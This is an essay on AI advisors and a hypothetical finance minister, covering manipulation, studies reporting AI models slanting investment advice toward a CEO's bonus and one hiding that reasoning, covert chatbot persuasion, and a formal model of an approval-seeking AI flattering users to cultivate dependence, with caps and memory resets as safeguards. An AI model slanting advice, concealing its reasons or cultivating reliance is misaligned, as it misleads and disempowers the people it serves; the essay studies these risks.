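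In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a manipulator as someone who chooses a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. The manipulator need not intend to mislead. One can tell a persuader from a manipulator by asking whether he would have switched methods if the chosen one had revealed no reasons. Nagging and guilt trips count as manipulation on this view. A politician who doesn't care about the environment also manipulates voters if she gives them sound arguments for protecting it because those arguments win votes.

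Klenk's verdict that the politician manipulated her voters is hard to accept, because they received good reasons and could check them. By the same standard, an economist is manipulating the minister if he gives her a flawless analysis only to get his contract renewed. His motive matters mainly as a warning about what he might do if flawless analysis would no longer get it renewed. Klenk grants that manipulation is not always wrong, as when parents steer young children without explaining why.

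An advisor can be completely open about his aims and still influence the minister illegitimately, for example by nagging her or making her feel guilty. If he sulks for a week whenever she overrules him, he hides nothing, but she may start agreeing with him to avoid the sulking. So her colleagues cannot clear him just by establishing that he has no concealed agenda.

### Advisors without clear intentions

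The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a digital platform and keeps those that increase a target such as purchases. The algorithm could easily end up with forms of influence that nobody intended or foresaw, but that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

Bělohrad, Whitfield, Mills, Noggle and Renzo all define manipulation as requiring an intention or an attempt. Their definitions cover an AI system only if it has intentions of its own, or if its developer or operator set out to manipulate people. Noggle also points out that dozens of people may work on a political advertisement, which makes it unclear whose opinion of the reasons it offers should count. This problem is worse for a language model, because its advice depends on its developers, the people who rated its answers and the people who wrote its training text.

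The definition of manipulation as hidden influence works better for AI, because it depends on what the target is aware of. Klenk's works best, since it is easy to say that a system with no concerns lacks concern for people's reasons. It may be too easy, because a pocket calculator has no concerns either, yet it manipulates nobody. One way to avoid this problem is to apply Klenk's test to the process that selected the system's methods. If training rewarded answers for winning approval, whether or not they helped people understand, the methods came from a process that disregarded people's reasons. If training also penalised answers that persuaded people with bad arguments, the case for calling the system manipulative is much weaker.

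A concealed agenda requires an aim, which with an AI advisor may belong to an operator who has given the system secret instructions. If nobody holds such an aim, the advice may still be slanted, but there is no agenda to expose. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that users tend to experience a system's output as if an agent had produced it, even when they don't believe one did. The minister might therefore look for a motive in her AI advisor, find none, and wrongly conclude that the advice is impartial.

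### AI advice that favours the boss

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether AI models slant their advice toward the person they report to. They asked eight models to recommend investments to a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals. They told every model to be objective and to consider long-term shareholder value. They also told it that it reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an external audit firm, depending on the trial. These versions differed only in two sentences of the instructions and in the recipient named in the request.

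Each model also saw a document about the chief executive's pay. He would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to beat this target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000. The model then had to recommend how much to spend on one of three things: a $75,000 research programme, an $80,000 marketing campaign or a $75,000 machine. When the company was on course to miss the target, cancelling the research or the marketing would secure the bonus but risk losing future revenue. The machine served as a placebo. Accountants do not charge the price of a machine against operating income at once, so delaying the purchase would not help the chief executive.

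So and Imas obtained 5,757 results and measured what percentage of the spending each model recommended cutting. The table shows their main findings on the research and marketing decisions. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Difference in recommended cut (percentage points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at risk or safe, model reports to chief executive | +8.1 | *p* < 0.001 |
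| Bonus at risk or safe, model reports to board | +3.5 | *p* = 0.021 |
| Bonus at risk or safe, model reports to audit firm | +4.3 | *p* = 0.010 |
| Extra effect of reporting to chief executive instead of audit firm | +3.8 | 95% interval −1.1 to +8.6 |
| Extra effect of reporting to chief executive instead of board or audit firm | +4.2 | 95% interval −0.1 to +8.3 |

The placebo showed no detectable effect under any reporting line, so the models were not simply more cautious about all spending when the company was about to miss its target. But some response to a shortfall may be reasonable, and models that reported to the board or the auditor responded too. The case for loyalty depends on the last two rows, whose intervals both include zero. So and Imas call the effect significant based on one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and give *p*-values of 0.065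 and 0.027. Two-sided tests give 0.129 and 0.055.

A follow-up with four of the models provides better evidence. All of them reported to the chief executive, but So and Imas varied who would get the bonus. Putting the chief executive's bonus at risk increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points, compared with 4.2 points when the bonus belonged to another executive, to whom the model did not report. The gap was 8.0 points (90 per cent interval 2.6 to 13.4), and all four models showed a gap.

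In another version, nobody got a bonus, and the only thing at stake was the earnings forecast the company had given shareholders. The increase was 13.6 points, slightly more than for the chief executive's bonus. This version is less comparable, So and Imas warn, because it replaces a personal reward with a company goal. Even so, the result raises the possibility that the models treat a target as worth hitting when it comes with the authority of the boss or the firm. That would still slant their advice, but it is different from favouring the boss's financial interests.

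Another follow-up told the models how much future value the company would lose by cutting research. The difference between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor grew to 7.8 points, but mostly because those reporting to the auditor became more reluctant to cut when the bonus was at risk. This figure also leaves out one model, which So and Imas excluded after seeing that its results ran strongly the other way. With that model included, the difference was 4.2 points.

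Five of the eight models in the main study showed significant effects of between 9.5 and 18.8 points when they reported to the chief executive. The other three, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o4-mini, showed no significant positive effect, and their estimates were slightly below zero. The result for o4-mini may not be stable, since it did favour the chief executive in the follow-up on who received the bonus. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests, to include some they expected to respond strongly and some weakly, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Most of the models were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

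Some models told the chief executive that a cut would secure his bonus, while others did not mention it. In one trial, the model calculated in its written reasoning that the cut would earn him the bonus and added that this should not be the main reason for it. The model's explanation to him covered only risks to the project and near-term returns. So and Imas do not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, because a short explanation leaves out much of the reasoning behind it.

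So and Imas therefore found slant toward a supervisor's private interest, not a secret goal of any AI's own. Unusually, the principal is the one who gains from the slant. But a chief executive's interests as principal include the company's, just as a finance minister's include those of her office. An AI advisor that recommended tax cuts because they would help the minister win the next election might please her while letting down the public. A conscientious minister would weigh the advisor's forecasts differently if she knew that her re-election prospects had affected them.

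### Covert argument and open argument

A hidden aim can make advice illegitimate without making it more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

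Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot had a real concealed agenda, supplied by the researchers. But the experiment does not prove that hiding an aim weakens an argument, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, whereas in the open conversation the persuasion began at the start. The groups therefore probably differed both in how much argument they encountered and in whether they could recognise it.

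Persuasion may well depend on the amount of argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI systems won, apparently because they could supply more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose cannot supply information at that rate without revealing that purpose. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models explicitly instructed to argue for one side persuaded people, while models left to their natural leanings had no detectable effect.

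Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is less reassuring for the minister, who starts such a conversation herself before every major decision. She also nearly always follows her advisor's recommendations, so he only has to recommend the rescue, not change her views on banking. Concealing his aim helps him mainly by protecting her existing trust in him.

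How worrying an attempt to persuade is depends on more than how far it moves opinion. The open conversation moved opinion far more, but the people in it could see what the chatbot was trying to do, and could argue back or discount what it told them. People in the covert group had a legitimate complaint even if their opinions barely moved, because the chatbot's aim was hidden and they had no reason to do either.

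### Whether disclosure cures the problem

Disclosing a hidden aim can backfire, even though it is the obvious remedy when hiding the aim is what makes the advice illegitimate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied people who had to estimate an uncertain quantity with help from an advisor whose incentives differed from theirs. Those who learned of the conflict of interest generally discounted the advice less than they should have. Disclosure could also make advisors exaggerate more, both to make up for the discounting they expected and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) investigated both effects further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

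Suppose a bank's assets are worth 100 million. An advisor with a secret stake in the bank values them at 120 million, and the minister believes him. If the advisor discloses his stake, he might raise his figure to 140 million, and she might subtract 10 million to be safe. Her estimate would then be 30 million too high instead of 20 million, even though she knows about the stake.

According to Cain, disclosing a conflict of interest works only if the person advised can estimate how much the conflict has influenced the advice and correct for that influence, and if the disclosure does no uncorrected harm of its own.

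Disclosing a conflict of interest often fails to protect the person being advised. Most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, so they underestimate the bias of an advisor who seems honest. Many patients accept that such conflicts affect doctors in general but cannot imagine that they affect their own doctor. Correcting for a biased figure is also difficult, because numbers influence people's estimates even when they are obviously irrelevant. In one study, people turned the last digits of their phone numbers into a year and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and their guesses were biased toward that year. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. A minister who learns that her advisor's savings depend on a proposed rescue may find it awkward to refuse.

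Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harmful effects. But they argue that disclosure tends to succeed in laboratories when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Slanted advice is harder to discount when the advisor sincerely believes it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also find that mandatory disclosure can make things worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. The minister always asks the same advisor, so she cannot rely much on competition.

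With AI, disclosure often means a label. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. But such a label shows only where a message came from. The minister could not learn from it whether someone had instructed the system to favour a bank.

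When So and Imas asked AI models to state any conflicts of interest before making a recommendation, the effect of the chief executive's bonus fell by an average of 2.4 points across four models. But the 90 per cent interval ran from a 3.0-point increase to a 7.8-point reduction, so the request may have had no effect. Telling the models to consider all stakeholders did not help either. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9, but someone can only give that instruction if they already know about the conflict.

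Disclosure removes the concealment, but the advice may remain slanted or even become more so. The minister still needs to know about her advisor's shares to decide what to do about them. Once she knows, she would do better to make him sell the shares, or to ask someone else about that bank, than to rely on her own ability to discount his advice.

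## When reliance on an advisor becomes cultivated dependence

Suppose the minister's advisor sells his bank shares and has no other hidden aim. The minister still acts on forecasts she cannot check, and after three years she may be unable to manage without them. Whether her colleagues should worry depends on how she came to rely on him.

### Why it can be rational to rely on advice one cannot check

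In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. He thinks it is still rational to hold them, because a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. She doesn't need to have the expert's evidence, or even be able to understand it.

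Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than experts do. A layperson may still raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are any good. The layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her.

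Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. He notes that many authors of such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The minister could ask other economists whether her advisor is any good, and Hardwig would approve, but she would then be relying on even more experts.

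Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert may have an interest in the outcome, for example, or may be lying, covering for his peers, or refusing to admit a mistake. These personal charges matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because another economist could test a biased advisor's argument on its merits, while the minister can only judge whether the advisor is trustworthy.

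Hardwig also limits his argument to beliefs for which there is evidence. The argument therefore gives the minister a reason to defer to her advisor about how a pension cut would affect borrowing costs, but not about whether pensioners should bear the cost. An advisor who simply recommends the cut has answered both questions, and she may not notice that she has let him answer the second.

Hardwig holds that the minister's reasons for trusting her advisor are evidence only that he knows what he is talking about. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) replies that they are also evidence for what he tells her. She may rationally believe him on either view, but Almassi's makes it easier to see why her trust should come in degrees. A forecaster who is right 90 times in 100 provides stronger evidence than one who is right 55 times.

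Deferring completely to an advisor sometimes works better than compromising between the advisor's judgment and one's own. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of two ventures would raise more money. The best human results were right in three out of five comparisons, and the best AI model in nearly four out of five. Combining human and AI judgments produced less accurate forecasts than using the AI alone. This was a single forecasting task, and people may add more where they know something the AI does not. But a minister who slightly adjusts every forecast to feel that she has contributed may be making the forecasts worse.

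### Reliance, lost skill and cultivated dependence

Reliance is warranted when the advice is good enough, compared with what the minister could do otherwise, to justify acting on it without a full check. Even very heavy reliance may be entirely warranted.

The minister can also lose skills she no longer uses. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. Similarly, in her first year the minister may have been able to estimate how much a rise in interest rates would add to the government's debt payments. She stopped making these estimates because the advisor's were better and always ready, and now she can't make them. Nobody has wronged her, and she may not miss the skill.

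An advisor cultivates dependence when his conduct makes a decision-maker rely on him more, although his advice has not improved. He might praise her judgment whenever she agrees with him and bring up one of her old mistakes whenever she doesn't. He might also give her conclusions without the calculations behind them, so that she has to come back to him with every question.

Lost skill makes it harder to say how much reliance is warranted. In the earlier example, the minister made 30 more right decisions in every 100 by following the advisor. If lack of practice reduces the number she gets right on her own from 60 to 50, following him gains her 40. Her reliance on him is now better justified, but only because she has got worse. An advisor who discouraged her from practising should not be able to defend himself by pointing out how badly she would do without him. Her results with him should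 instead be compared with how well she would be deciding by now if he had not discouraged her.

### How to tell the difference

The minister's colleagues can start by checking whether her reliance on the advisor depends on how good his advice is. Suppose he is right about debt 90% of the time but about bank rescues only 55% of the time, while she alone is right 60% of the time on either subject. She should usually follow him on debt and be much more sceptical about rescues. If she follows him equally often on both, something other than the quality of his advice is driving her reliance. It is also a bad sign if two of his forecasts go badly wrong and she doesn't question him more closely afterwards.

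This check needs a longer record than her colleagues will usually have. Forty major decisions in three years might include only three bank rescues. An advisor who is right 55% of the time would get all three right about one time in six, so they could learn little from a perfect record on rescues.

They can also find out whether she can still decide alone by asking her to write down a provisional decision and her reasons before she opens the advisor's paper. The fair test is whether she can reach a sensible decision with the ministry's figures but without the advisor, since nobody should expect her to produce her own forecasts. If she can't, she depends on him, but her colleagues won't yet know whether she has lost the ability or never had it, because she came to the job with no training in economics. Notes from her first year in office would show which is true.

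To establish that an advisor is cultivating a decision-maker's dependence, her colleagues have to look at what he does. A good advisor offers both praise and criticism, so they need to check whether his praise depends on the quality of her reasoning or on whether she agrees with him. An honest advisor will sometimes tell her that she has argued well for a conclusion he rejects. He will also tell her when he is unsure, and when a decision is simple enough for her to make without him. With an AI advisor, her colleagues can test this directly by submitting the same argument twice, once ending in agreement with the system's recommendation and once in disagreement, and comparing the responses.

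### The cost of following accurate advice

Good advice can have drawbacks even when the advisor does nothing to encourage dependence. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. Chess suits the experiment because computers play it far better than people and researchers can measure the quality of every move.

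The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an *action signal*. In others, it gave an *attention signal*, warning the player that the moment was critical without recommending a move. In the rest, the players had no help.

Action signals improved the moves they applied to, but players then did worse on the following moves, when they had to think for themselves again. They made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. Attention signals improved the critical moves by less, but players also played better afterwards. Overall, both kinds of signal were better than no help. Expert players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players gained less from a bare warning.

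Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals, where the AI gave players the move, disrupted the players' concentration and reduced their effort. They report that players decided quickly when they received these signals, and that one participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the signals without calculating.

Another possible explanation is that the advice leads players into positions that are too difficult for them. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move according to a strong AI assumes that the best moves will follow it, and people may not manage those. For example, a computer might recommend giving up a knight for an attack that succeeds only if the next five moves are exact. A player who takes this advice may then blunder without having become any lazier. The quick decisions and the participant's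 remark favour the reduced-effort explanation, but both could be true.

The explanations suggest different remedies for the minister. If recommendations make her think less, the advisor could sometimes tell her only where to look, for instance at how much of a bank's funding could disappear within a week, and let her work out what to do. Such bare warnings may not help her much until she has learned more, because she is closer to the weaker chess players than to the masters. If she can't carry out his plans, he should recommend simpler ones. A bank rescue that depends on six months of skilful negotiation is bad advice to a minister who negotiates poorly, even if it is the rescue he would choose himself.

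The experiment shows that an accurate recommendation can leave people worse at the decisions that come straight after it. An advisor who is present for only some of the minister's decisions could therefore improve those and harm others, and a record of the advised decisions would show only the improvement. The experiment did not test cultivated dependence, because nobody designed the AI tool to make players need it. It also did not test whether players lost skill over months or years, because the harm appeared within the same games.

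### Why an advisor who wants approval might cultivate dependence

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making a powerful AI safe by "boxing" it, for example by letting it answer questions but giving it no way to act. People could then ignore any bad answer. Oberman, of McGill University, objects that although people can ignore any single answer, how much they follow the AI's advice changes over the course of the relationship, and the AI's own messages can cause that change.

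Oberman models an advisor that has no political aims or wish to harm anyone and is rewarded only by the approval each message receives. In every round, it can give either the most helpful answer available or an engaging, flattering answer that is slightly less useful but makes the person more reliant. People who already defer to an advisor question it less, so Oberman assumes that they rate the same answer more highly. The flattering answer therefore earns a little less approval now but increases approval in every later round.

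Whether an advisor benefits from cultivating dependence depends on how long the relationship lasts. Oberman compares the advisor to a firm that sells at low prices to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. An advisor who expects to stay for ten years has a reason to make the minister need him, even if he wants only her good opinion, while one who will be gone in a week has no such reason.

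### The model in numbers

The table lists the quantities in the model, with the values from one of Oberman's examples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ε(*t*) | Influence in round *t*: the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice | Starts at 0 |
| δ | The fraction of this influence that fades in each round | 0 |
| η | How strongly a message builds reliance; zero for a plain, helpful answer | 0.01 if cultivating |
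| α | The extra approval per round from a person who always follows the advice, compared with one who never does | 1 |
| *c* | The approval that the advisor gives up now by sending a cultivating message | 0.1 |
| γ | How much the advisor values approval in the next round, relative to the same approval now | 0.95 |

Oberman's use of "influence" for ε is narrower than the ordinary one. In this model, the person either acts as the message directs, with probability ε, or does what she would have done anyway. Influence changes from one round to the next as follows:

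ε(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(1 − ε(*t*))

The first term is the influence left after fading. The second is what the latest message adds, which is proportional to the share of her behaviour that the advisor does not yet direct. With no fading, a cultivating message raises influence from 0 to 0.01, but from 0.20 to only 0.208. If influence fades and the advisor cultivates in every round, influence levels off at η / (η + δ), which is one half when the two rates are equal.

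The advisor's reward in each round is *q* + αε, where *q* is the approval for the message's content and αε is the extra approval that comes from existing reliance. If the message cultivates reliance, *q* is lower by *c*.

Take the first cultivating message. It costs the advisor 0.1 at once and raises influence by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. When γ is 0.95, all the later rounds together are worth 19 times as much as the present one, because 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on add up to 19. The message therefore earns 0.19 and costs 0.1, so it pays. When γ is 0.90, the later rounds are worth only 9 times as much, so the message earns 0.09 and doesn't pay. In general, cultivation starts to pay when γ exceeds this threshold:

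γ* = *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

In the example, the threshold γ* is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.909. Cultivation is less attractive when influence fades. If 5 per cent faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an advisor with a γ of 0.95 would never cultivate.

If influence does not fade, the advisor cultivates at first and then stops, because each message adds less influence than the one before. It stops when influence reaches 1 − *c*(1 − γ) / (αηγ), which is about 0.47 in the example. Reaching that level from zero takes 64 cultivating messages. Forty major decisions would not be enough, but an advisor who briefed the minister every working day could send that many in about three months. A more patient advisor, with γ = 0.99, would continue until influence reached about 0.90.

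After that the advisor gives only helpful answers, so anyone who began observing then would see an exemplary advisor, but the influence remains. In Oberman's example, the person chooses in each round between a difficult task that she values and an easy one that she does not. Left alone, she would always choose the difficult task, but the advisor can direct her to the easy one. At an influence of 0.47, she can be sure of doing what she values only 53 per cent of the time.

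Drawing on the idea of domination, or being subject to another's unchecked power, Oberman measures her power by what she could secure against the worst messages the advisor might send. By this measure, her power falls even if the advisor is kind and always recommends the task she would have chosen. She loses nothing in practice, but she is less able to resist if the advisor changes.

### What a cap or a memory reset can achieve

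Testing an advisor only before it starts work does not solve the problem. The minister might ignore a new AI system almost completely in its first week, when a test would find almost no influence, but follow it in half of her decisions by the end of the year. Reading its messages one at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what she would have done anyway.

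One alternative is to cap influence at a level the advisor cannot raise. For example, the ministry could choose 70 per cent of major decisions by lot and have officials who never see the advisor's papers prepare them. If this kept influence at or below 0.30, the person in Oberman's example could be sure of doing what she values at least 70 per cent of the time, whatever the advisor did. The advisor would still have an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

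A cap on how many decisions a minister can base on an advisor's advice also limits good influence. For example, an advisor might be right 90 times in 100, while the minister is right 60 times in 100 on her own. If she follows the advisor on only 30 randomly chosen decisions out of 100 and makes the other 70 herself, she gets 69 right instead of 90. The cap protects her against bad advice, but in this case it leads to 21 fewer right decisions in every 100.

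The protection can also be weaker than it sounds, because one bad decision may spoil later ones. If the best possible result in each round is worth 1, Oberman proves that a cap of ε̄ limits the total loss to ε̄ / (1 − γ)². But no one can lose more than 1 / (1 − γ) in any case, so this guarantee is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ. When γ is 0.95, the cap must be below 5 per cent, which would leave almost no room for advice.

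The other safeguard is a *reset*, which returns influence to a low starting level after a fixed number of rounds. Oberman has in mind an AI system whose memory someone wipes at the end of each session. A reset removes the incentive to cultivate if it comes before the later gains in approval exceed the initial loss. With the values in the table, a cultivating message in the first round loses the advisor 0.1. It gains the advisor 0.097 over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session, and 0.102 over the 15 later rounds of a 16-round session. The advisor's best strategy is therefore to cultivate in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

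The boundary is this sharp because of the numbers in the example, which does not show that 15 is a safe length for real conversations. A reset also does not limit an advisor's influence within a session. A trusting minister may begin every session by following most of the advice, and a charming advisor may win her over in an afternoon.

Resets face a further difficulty in practice, because influence in the model is a property of the person, and wiping an AI's memory does not remove it. The minister may open a new session with a system that has no memory of her and trust it as much as before. Short sessions could still remove the system's incentive to cultivate her dependence if its training counted only the approval it received within a session. But to regain her independence, she would probably need a long break from the system or practice at deciding without it.

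Neither safeguard undoes what the advisor has already caused. Suppose the advisor keeps urging the minister to sell the state railway, which she could never buy back, and a cap holds his influence at 5 per cent, so that she has a 5 per cent chance of selling it in each round. The chance that she still has it is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 per cent, after 14 rounds and about 10 per cent after 45. A reset before the sale might help her keep the railway for longer, but it could not reverse a sale she had already made.

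Oberman acknowledges that both safeguards have drawbacks. A reset also destroys memory and continuity that benefit people, and a cap imposed by an institution depends on people who may be using the same AI. If the officials who prepare the minister's other decisions all consult her advisor privately, the cap has no practical effect.

### What the model leaves out

The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it. Oberman deliberately leaves out the person who uses advice to form her own plan, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a different route. This omission is serious for anyone trying to separate advice from capture, because using advice this way is the central case of legitimate influence. If an advisor recommends borrowing for thirty years, the minister may infer that he expects interest rates to rise, and bring forward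 a loan she had planned for next year. The advisor has then changed her decision by giving her information to reason with.

The model also assumes that the decision-maker is equally likely to follow good and bad advice, so it leaves out the best sign of warranted reliance, that she follows good advice more often. Two ministers might each act on 47 per cent of their advisors' recommendations, one because she has picked out the sound ones and the other because she has stopped reading the arguments. Both would have the same ε, although only the second has lost any control.

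Oberman briefly considers a person who can also reason from the advisor's messages. She could secure at least as much as someone who only obeys or ignores them, so the limits on how much she can lose to an advisor still hold, but they overstate her loss. This advantage disappears when the advisor's influence is total, because her own plans then never take effect. Whether her power declines steadily as influence grows from none to total is an open question.

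*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* starts from the case that Oberman leaves out. It models a person who has some private information, receives a recommendation from an AI, and may combine the two imperfectly. The AI's effect depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows and how badly the person misuses what it adds. One possible mistake is to treat overlapping information as independent. Suppose the minister starts undecided, and her hunch and the advisor's recommendation are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they agree and are independent, she can be 94 per cent confident. If both come from the same ministry forecast, she should be only 80 per cent confident. A minister who overlooks the shared source will trust the advice too much, even if the advisor does nothing to encourage it.

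Oberman also holds the person's values fixed and leaves changes in them to future work. In the model, an advisor can stop the minister from getting what she wants but cannot change what she wants, whereas a real advisor may do both. If three years of briefings have persuaded her to care less about pensioners, her decisions may match her new wishes perfectly, and the model would show no loss.

Oberman's model also treats skill as fixed, though he accepts that people get worse at tasks they stop doing and that neither a cap nor a reset, as he models them, repairs this. A reset might return the minister's influence score to zero when she is least able to decide alone.

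The assumptions about approval need as much scrutiny, because the values of α, *c* and η are illustrations, not measurements of any real advisor. If reliance brought no extra approval, α would be zero and the advisor would never gain from cultivating it. If flattery lost the advisor no immediate approval, *c* would be zero and any advisor who cared about the future at all would gain from flattering. Flattery might even earn *more* immediate approval than the most helpful answer, in which case an advisor with no interest in the future would also flatter, and short sessions would not prevent it. But some people dislike flattery, and a minister who caught her advisor at it might dismiss him, which would make *c* much larger than 0.1.

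The model therefore gives no estimate of how often advisors cultivate dependence. It does prove that, under stated conditions, wanting approval is enough to make cultivating dependence worthwhile, even for an advisor with no hidden agenda. Those conditions suggest what to investigate in a real case, above all whether the minister rates the same advice more highly as she comes to rely on it, and whether the advisor benefits when she does.

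### Reliance that a person would endorse

The model counts all growth in ε as lost power, so the minister's colleagues cannot use it to decide which reliance to accept. The AI developer Anthropic has adopted a standard that might help them. It published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants the models to avoid flattering users or encouraging excessive reliance that is not in a user's genuine interest. The document states, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

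The standard permits a great deal of reliance. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

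This standard handles lost skill better than a rule against dependence would. The minister may be glad to have forgotten how to calculate debt payments if that gives her more time for decisions only she can make. She would be much less likely to approve of losing the ability to explain her own budget. The standard also counts against most cultivated dependence, because few people would approve of an advisor who kept mentioning their old mistakes to stop them disagreeing.

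The test of whether someone would, on reflection, endorse their reliance is harder to apply to a minister than to someone who wants a piece of code. Her dependence affects parliament and the public, and she might endorse an arrangement that saves her work but leaves nobody in the government able to challenge the advisor. She would have to reflect as the holder of an office, not only as a busy person. Her reflection is also less reliable if the advisor has shaped it. If he has convinced her that she is hopeless with numbers, she may sincerely endorse relying on him for all of them.

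The constitution states what Anthropic intends and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match, so the minister's colleagues would have to check an AI advisor's conduct against the standard, as they would a human's. Suppose the minister says in her first week that she wants to be able to defend her budgets in parliament without help. If an advisor then hands her a finished speech every time and never explains the figures, the advisor is, however good the speeches are, encouraging a reliance she has already rejected.

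## When an advisor crowds out other sources

A minister can find out whether her advisor deserves her trust only by comparing his advice with other people's. When she took office, she could ask the ministry's forecasters, the central bank or a university economist. Three years later she may hear only from him, and then she has nothing to compare his advice with.

### Three routes to a single source

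The advisor may have shut out the decision-maker's other sources, for example by insisting on seeing every economic paper before it reaches her or by telling her that the forecasters leak to newspapers.

The decision-maker may also have stopped asking the forecasters because her advisor is better. If the forecasters are right 75% of the time and take a week, while he is right 90% of the time and answers the same evening, she has little reason to wait for them.

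If a minister relies on one advisor, the ministry's other forecasters may leave for other jobs because nobody reads their papers. The ministry doesn't replace them, and it lets its subscription to detailed bank data lapse. If the minister then wants a second opinion, she has to recruit and train a new team, and she will probably ask the advisor whom to hire.

An advisor can crowd out other sources without deliberately shutting them out. Carpenter and Moss require intent for capture, so by their definition a minister who relies on one advisor because her forecasters drifted away is not captured. That seems too narrow if capture is a condition of the decision-maker. While the forecasters still work for her, she can start listening to them again, and it would be odd to call her captured. If the advisor's forecasts begin to favour the banks after the forecasters have gone, nobody can tell her,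 and her decisions will serve the banks just as they would if he had driven the forecasters out. Capture can therefore happen without anyone planning it, although a minister whose only advisor is still sound is only at risk of it. Intent matters more for the remedy. Her colleagues should probably dismiss an advisor who hid papers from her, but if he was merely good at his job, they should pay for some forecasters.

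### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, and who would hear about every new development in the New York art world but might miss the country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders, but they have already learned to distrust them.

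Exposure to the missing sources can end a bubble. If the minister has simply stopped asking the forecasters, a colleague can put their paper on her desk, and she has no reason to dismiss it. But suppose the advisor has warned her that the forecasters will defend the bank supervisors because they all trained together. When she reads a paper that defends the supervisors, it confirms his warning, and she trusts him more. More such papers from the forecasters would only increase that trust. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*.

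Nguyen thinks the way out of an echo chamber is to rebuild trust. His example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to lead white nationalists. At college, a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained his trust, and Black eventually abandoned the movement. The minister's colleagues would likewise do better to send someone she already trusts than more evidence.

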